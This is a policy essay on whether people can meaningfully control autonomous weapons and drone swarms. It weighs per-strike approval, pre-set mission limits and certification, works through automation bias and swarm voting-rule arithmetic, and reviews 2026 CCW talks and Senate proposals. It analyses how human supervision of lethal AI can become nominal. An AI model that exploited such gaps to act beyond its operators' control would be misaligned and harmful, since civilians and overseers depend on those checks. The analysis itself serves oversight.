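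In June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, followed by annual reviews. The White House wanted the update to keep pace with AI and ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command". That protects a commander's authority over the machines, but a swarm that obeys its orders can still attack civilians, such as passengers on a bus.

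The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the doctrine envisions a move from humans initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, because the doctrine describes the future and the official described current practice, but a person who only monitors actions that AI initiates is on the loop rather than in it.

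### A person judges each attack

Article 36's position fits well with what the law of war requires of an attacker. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that identifying a target is only part of the decision. The parties to a conflict must also distinguish civilians from combatants, take feasible precautions and avoid disproportionate harm to civilians. Whether the expected harm from attacking a truck is disproportionate depends on the military value of destroying it at that moment and on who is nearby, and a label such as "truck, 95%" does not provide either piece of information.

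Separate judgments also limit the damage from a single fault. If a software update makes the system classify every bus as a truck, a person must still approve each strike, and each approval is a chance to catch the error before it causes many deaths.

The hardest objection to answer is that a rule can require a supervisor to approve strikes but can't ensure that the supervisor judges each one. The students in Skitka's experiment followed most of their automated aid's wrong instructions, and a supervisor with too little time to review every strike may approve them all without considering any. Supporters can reply that an armed force should give each supervisor fewer drones. That is a good reply for attacks on trucks, but it doesn't help a ship that has 50 seconds to stop five missiles.

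Supporters of meaningful human control also have to specify what counts as one attack. If a whole mission by 20 drones is a single attack, a commander can judge it once, before launch, and let the drones complete it without further human judgment. To rule this out, the requirement for human judgment has to apply to each target or each strike.

### A person sets limits beforehand

Commanders have long used weapons whose exact effects they can't follow, such as artillery and homing torpedoes, and they control these mainly by deciding where and when to fire. Applying the same approach to drones would mean limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of strikes. The commander can set these limits calmly, with legal advice and a map showing where the schools are. The limits still apply when communications are jammed, as long as the drones store them on board.

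The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has recommended limits of this kind since 2021, along with human supervision and the ability to intervene, but it doesn't consider them sufficient for every weapon. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the ICRC wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest.

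The objection is that the facts can change after launch. Suppose civilian vehicles enter an area at random, once every four hours on average. The chance that at least one enters during a one-hour mission is 1 − e^(−1/4), or 22%. For a ten-minute mission, it is 4%. Shortening a mission therefore gives real control over the risk, but some risk remains, and a time limit can't stop a drone from attacking a vehicle that does arrive. Limits can also be too loose to mean anything, such as one that allows attacks on military vehicles anywhere in a province for the next month.

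### Certified performance instead of nominal supervision

Missy Cummings, whose experiments on operators appear throughout this literature, argued in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) for "meaningful human certification" in place of meaningful human control. People under stress make many mistakes, so she thinks the stronger safeguard is to prove through rigorous testing that a weapon performs well enough before anyone uses it.

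Simple arithmetic can support her argument. If software makes 1,000 proposals and 5% are wrong, a supervisor who follows wrong advice as often as Skitka's students did (65% of the time) would let through about 33 of the 50 errors. Software that is wrong only 1% of the time would make ten errors without a supervisor. Given only these two options, civilians should prefer the second. Adding a supervisor to the better software would cut its errors to six or seven, though, so her argument is strongest where supervision takes too much time or is used as an excuse for weaker testing.

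The most serious objection to certification is that an enemy can change the conditions after the tests. To show with 95% confidence that a weapon makes fewer than one error in 1,000 trials, testers need about 3,000 error-free trials in a row. Even then, the result applies only to conditions like those in the trials. The Pentagon's directive calls for testing against adaptive adversaries, which is the right aim, but testers can try only the tactics they have thought of.

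Certification also depends on an institution that takes it seriously. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey in which the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, asked ten officials about ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said that their project's requirements didn't align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The office that teaches staff about the principles had filled only three of its ten posts. Some of the projects were at an early stage and not all were weapons, so the survey isn't evidence that the Pentagon is fielding untested weapons.

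A certificate also doesn't settle who is responsible for the remaining errors. If a certified weapon hits a bus, the supervisor can cite the certificate, and the certifiers can say that the standard allowed one error in 1,000.

### Twenty drones over one area for an hour

Suppose a commander gives 20 drones an hour to find and destroy enemy trucks in an area two kilometres across. After 40 minutes, a school bus enters the area.

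| | Before launch | During the hour | When the bus arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person judges each attack | Give the supervisor few enough drones | Review every proposed strike | The supervisor has to recognise it |
| A person sets limits | Check for civilians, then limit targets, time and strikes | Watch for changes and recall the drones if necessary | Someone has to notice it and recall the drones |
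| Engineers certify performance | Check that the tests covered this terrain, weather and enemy | Watch for conditions the tests left out | The software has to recognise it |

If the drones propose 12 strikes during the hour, the supervisor needs only four minutes in total to judge them. But trucks often travel together, so most of the proposals may arrive within the same minute.

With limits set beforehand, the supervisor doesn't have to study every truck but must still watch the roads into the area for rare events, which people do badly. A cap of six strikes limits the number that can go wrong to six, but it doesn't affect which vehicles the drones hit.

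Certification leaves the supervisor the least to do, but the supervisor must still notice when conditions differ from those tested, which is perhaps the hardest thing to detect. For example, if the testers never flew in fog, the certificate no longer applies when fog comes in, although the display may look the same.

A force could use tested drones, limit the mission to a small area and a short time, and have a person approve each strike. In this case, combining all three safeguards would be much safer than using any one alone. But the force could also treat each safeguard as a reason to relax another, as when an approval step exempts a weapon from senior review.

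### Who decides when drones vote?

Several drones may see the same vehicle, such as a bus, and software has to combine their reports. The rule it uses can affect what happens to the bus more than anything the supervisor does.

Suppose five drones photograph each vehicle. Each drone has a 10% chance of mistaking a bus for a truck and a 10% chance of failing to recognise a real truck, and their errors are independent. The results depend on how many drones have to agree before the software reports a truck:

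| Rule | Buses reported as trucks | Trucks correctly reported |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 41% | Almost 100% |
| At least three of the five | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| All five | 0.001% | 59% |

Changing the rule from "three of five" to "any one" makes it nearly 50 times as likely that a bus is labeled as a truck. The supervisor sees the same truck symbol under both rules. If all five drones make the same mistakes, because they run the same software or see the bus from the same angle, voting doesn't help and 10% of buses are labeled as trucks under every rule.

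When five drones classify a target by majority vote, it is often impossible to attribute the decision to any one of them. If exactly three vote "truck", each of those votes was necessary, but if all five do, the result would have been the same without any one of them. It is more useful to ask who chose the voting rule. That person set the balance between missing trucks and hitting buses, perhaps years earlier in a supplier's office, without knowing where the drones would fly.

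Jamming can change the balance during a mission. Suppose the software takes a majority vote among the drones still connected. If two of the five drop out, two votes out of three are enough, and the share of buses reported as trucks rises from 0.9% to 2.8% without anyone changing a setting.

To satisfy the tracing condition, someone responsible for the mission has to understand the swarm's voting rule. The commander could choose the rule before launch, along with the area and duration, and the software could withhold target reports when too few drones remain. The supervisor's screen could show "three of five, all from the north" instead of a plain symbol. The Pentagon's directive already calls for technology that the relevant personnel can audit. For a swarm, the auditable data should include each drone's vote and the rule in force at the time.

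### Blame without control

Without such a record, an investigation may find only that the supervisor pressed "approve". The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that name. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human in a highly automated system can take the blame for something they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

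One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control-room light showed that the system had signaled a valve to close, but the valve had stuck open. Operators took the light as proof that the valve was closed and made the accident worse, and much of the early blame fell on them. A supervisor who sees a truck symbol and approves a strike may be in a similar position, because the symbol shows what the software concluded rather than what is on the road.

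Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that when an autonomous weapon commits what would normally be called a war crime, there may be nobody who can fairly be held responsible. Adding a human supervisor doesn't solve this problem if the organisation would be blaming that person for a mistake they couldn't have prevented.

*Statement on Box V* (2026), by the international campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, welcomes language in the draft international rules under which nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine, but argues that people can be meaningfully responsible only if they have meaningful control. If a government first insists that some human must always be responsible and leaves control for later, the supervisor is the easiest person to hold responsible.

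Some supervisors deserve the blame they get. The Navy's investigators thought the captain of the USS Gettysburg had enough information to know that he shouldn't fire. A fair inquiry into the strike on the bus would examine whether the supervisor had a usable picture, time to study it and the authority to refuse. If a commander had given one person 20 armed drones and expected an answer every five seconds, the commander would bear more of the responsibility.

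### What governments have agreed in Geneva

Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the treaty's parties agreed in 2013 to take up the subject, and experts met informally from 2014 to 2016. A more formal group of governmental experts later drafted possible rules in a "rolling text", which its chair revised during the talks.

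The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) would require states to ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control" across a weapon's life cycle. The phrase combines "judgement", the American term, with "control", the campaigners' term. Governments that favour certification or limits set in advance can accept it because the life cycle includes design, testing and planning. The phrase doesn't settle whether a person has to judge each strike.

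The same draft would require realistic testing, training for operators and commanders, and measures to prevent unintended bias as far as possible, including bias in data sets. Biased data could make software more likely to mistake certain people for fighters. Automation bias is a separate problem, because a supervisor can accept a wrong label whatever caused the error. In its March 2026 comments on the draft, Stop Killer Robots called automation bias a threat to meaningful human control. A duty to reduce it would be hard to enforce without testing how supervisors respond to wrong recommendations.

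Human Rights Watch (2026) urged negotiators to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control" in the chair's September draft. Otherwise, a government might claim that a person had supplied the judgment and software the control. Reaching Critical Will, which monitors the talks, reported that earlier in the year one delegation wanted to prohibit any system that doesn't allow for meaningful or context-appropriate human control. Under that proposal, the lack of such control would be a reason to ban a weapon, rather than a breach of a duty to manage it well.

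According to a United Nations transcript, the expert group's chair told delegates that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. The group agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether the instrument should be legally binding.

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without settling when supervision counts as meaningful human control. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed negotiating a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them could block a negotiating mandate.

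They agreed instead that the experts would spend two more years developing an instrument and would recommend what legal status it should have. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that in a UN General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had called for negotiations. Existing laws of war still apply to autonomous weapons, but they don't specify how closely a person has to supervise one.

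### What Congress has proposed

The US Senate Armed Services Committee has tried to make the American standard more concrete. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June. The draft would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and require autonomous weapons to have:

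- supervision by human operators, with enough data for them to monitor the system
- a way to intervene or end an attack, and a fail-safe that allows manual control
- records of the data and logic used to select targets

The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft would forbid using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not stop AI from helping to choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would ban.

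The records could be the most useful part for swarms. They could show which drones identified the bus as a truck and how the software combined their reports, so investigators wouldn't have to rely on the supervisor's memory. Near-miss reports would also help because, if supervision works, wrong proposals that supervisors reject are far more common than wrong strikes.

The draft's rules on intervention provide less control than they appear to. A "recall all" button would probably count as a way to end an attack, even if the supervisor had no time to see that one was going wrong. Manual control would also help little with 20 drones, since a person can steer only one or two at a time. The listed requirements concern the weapon's design and don't include a maximum number of weapons per operator or a minimum time for each decision. The draft would make commanders and operators ultimately responsible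 for the use of force. Without such limits, an overloaded operator could become what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", blamed for failures they had little control over.

The committee would rely on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that weapons work against adaptive adversaries. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

None of this was law by mid-November. The House and Senate still had to agree on a common text, and The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain because of disputes over spending and Iran. Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill on which the committee based its rules, is in line to chair the committee when Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). He could then propose the rules again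 if they fail this year.
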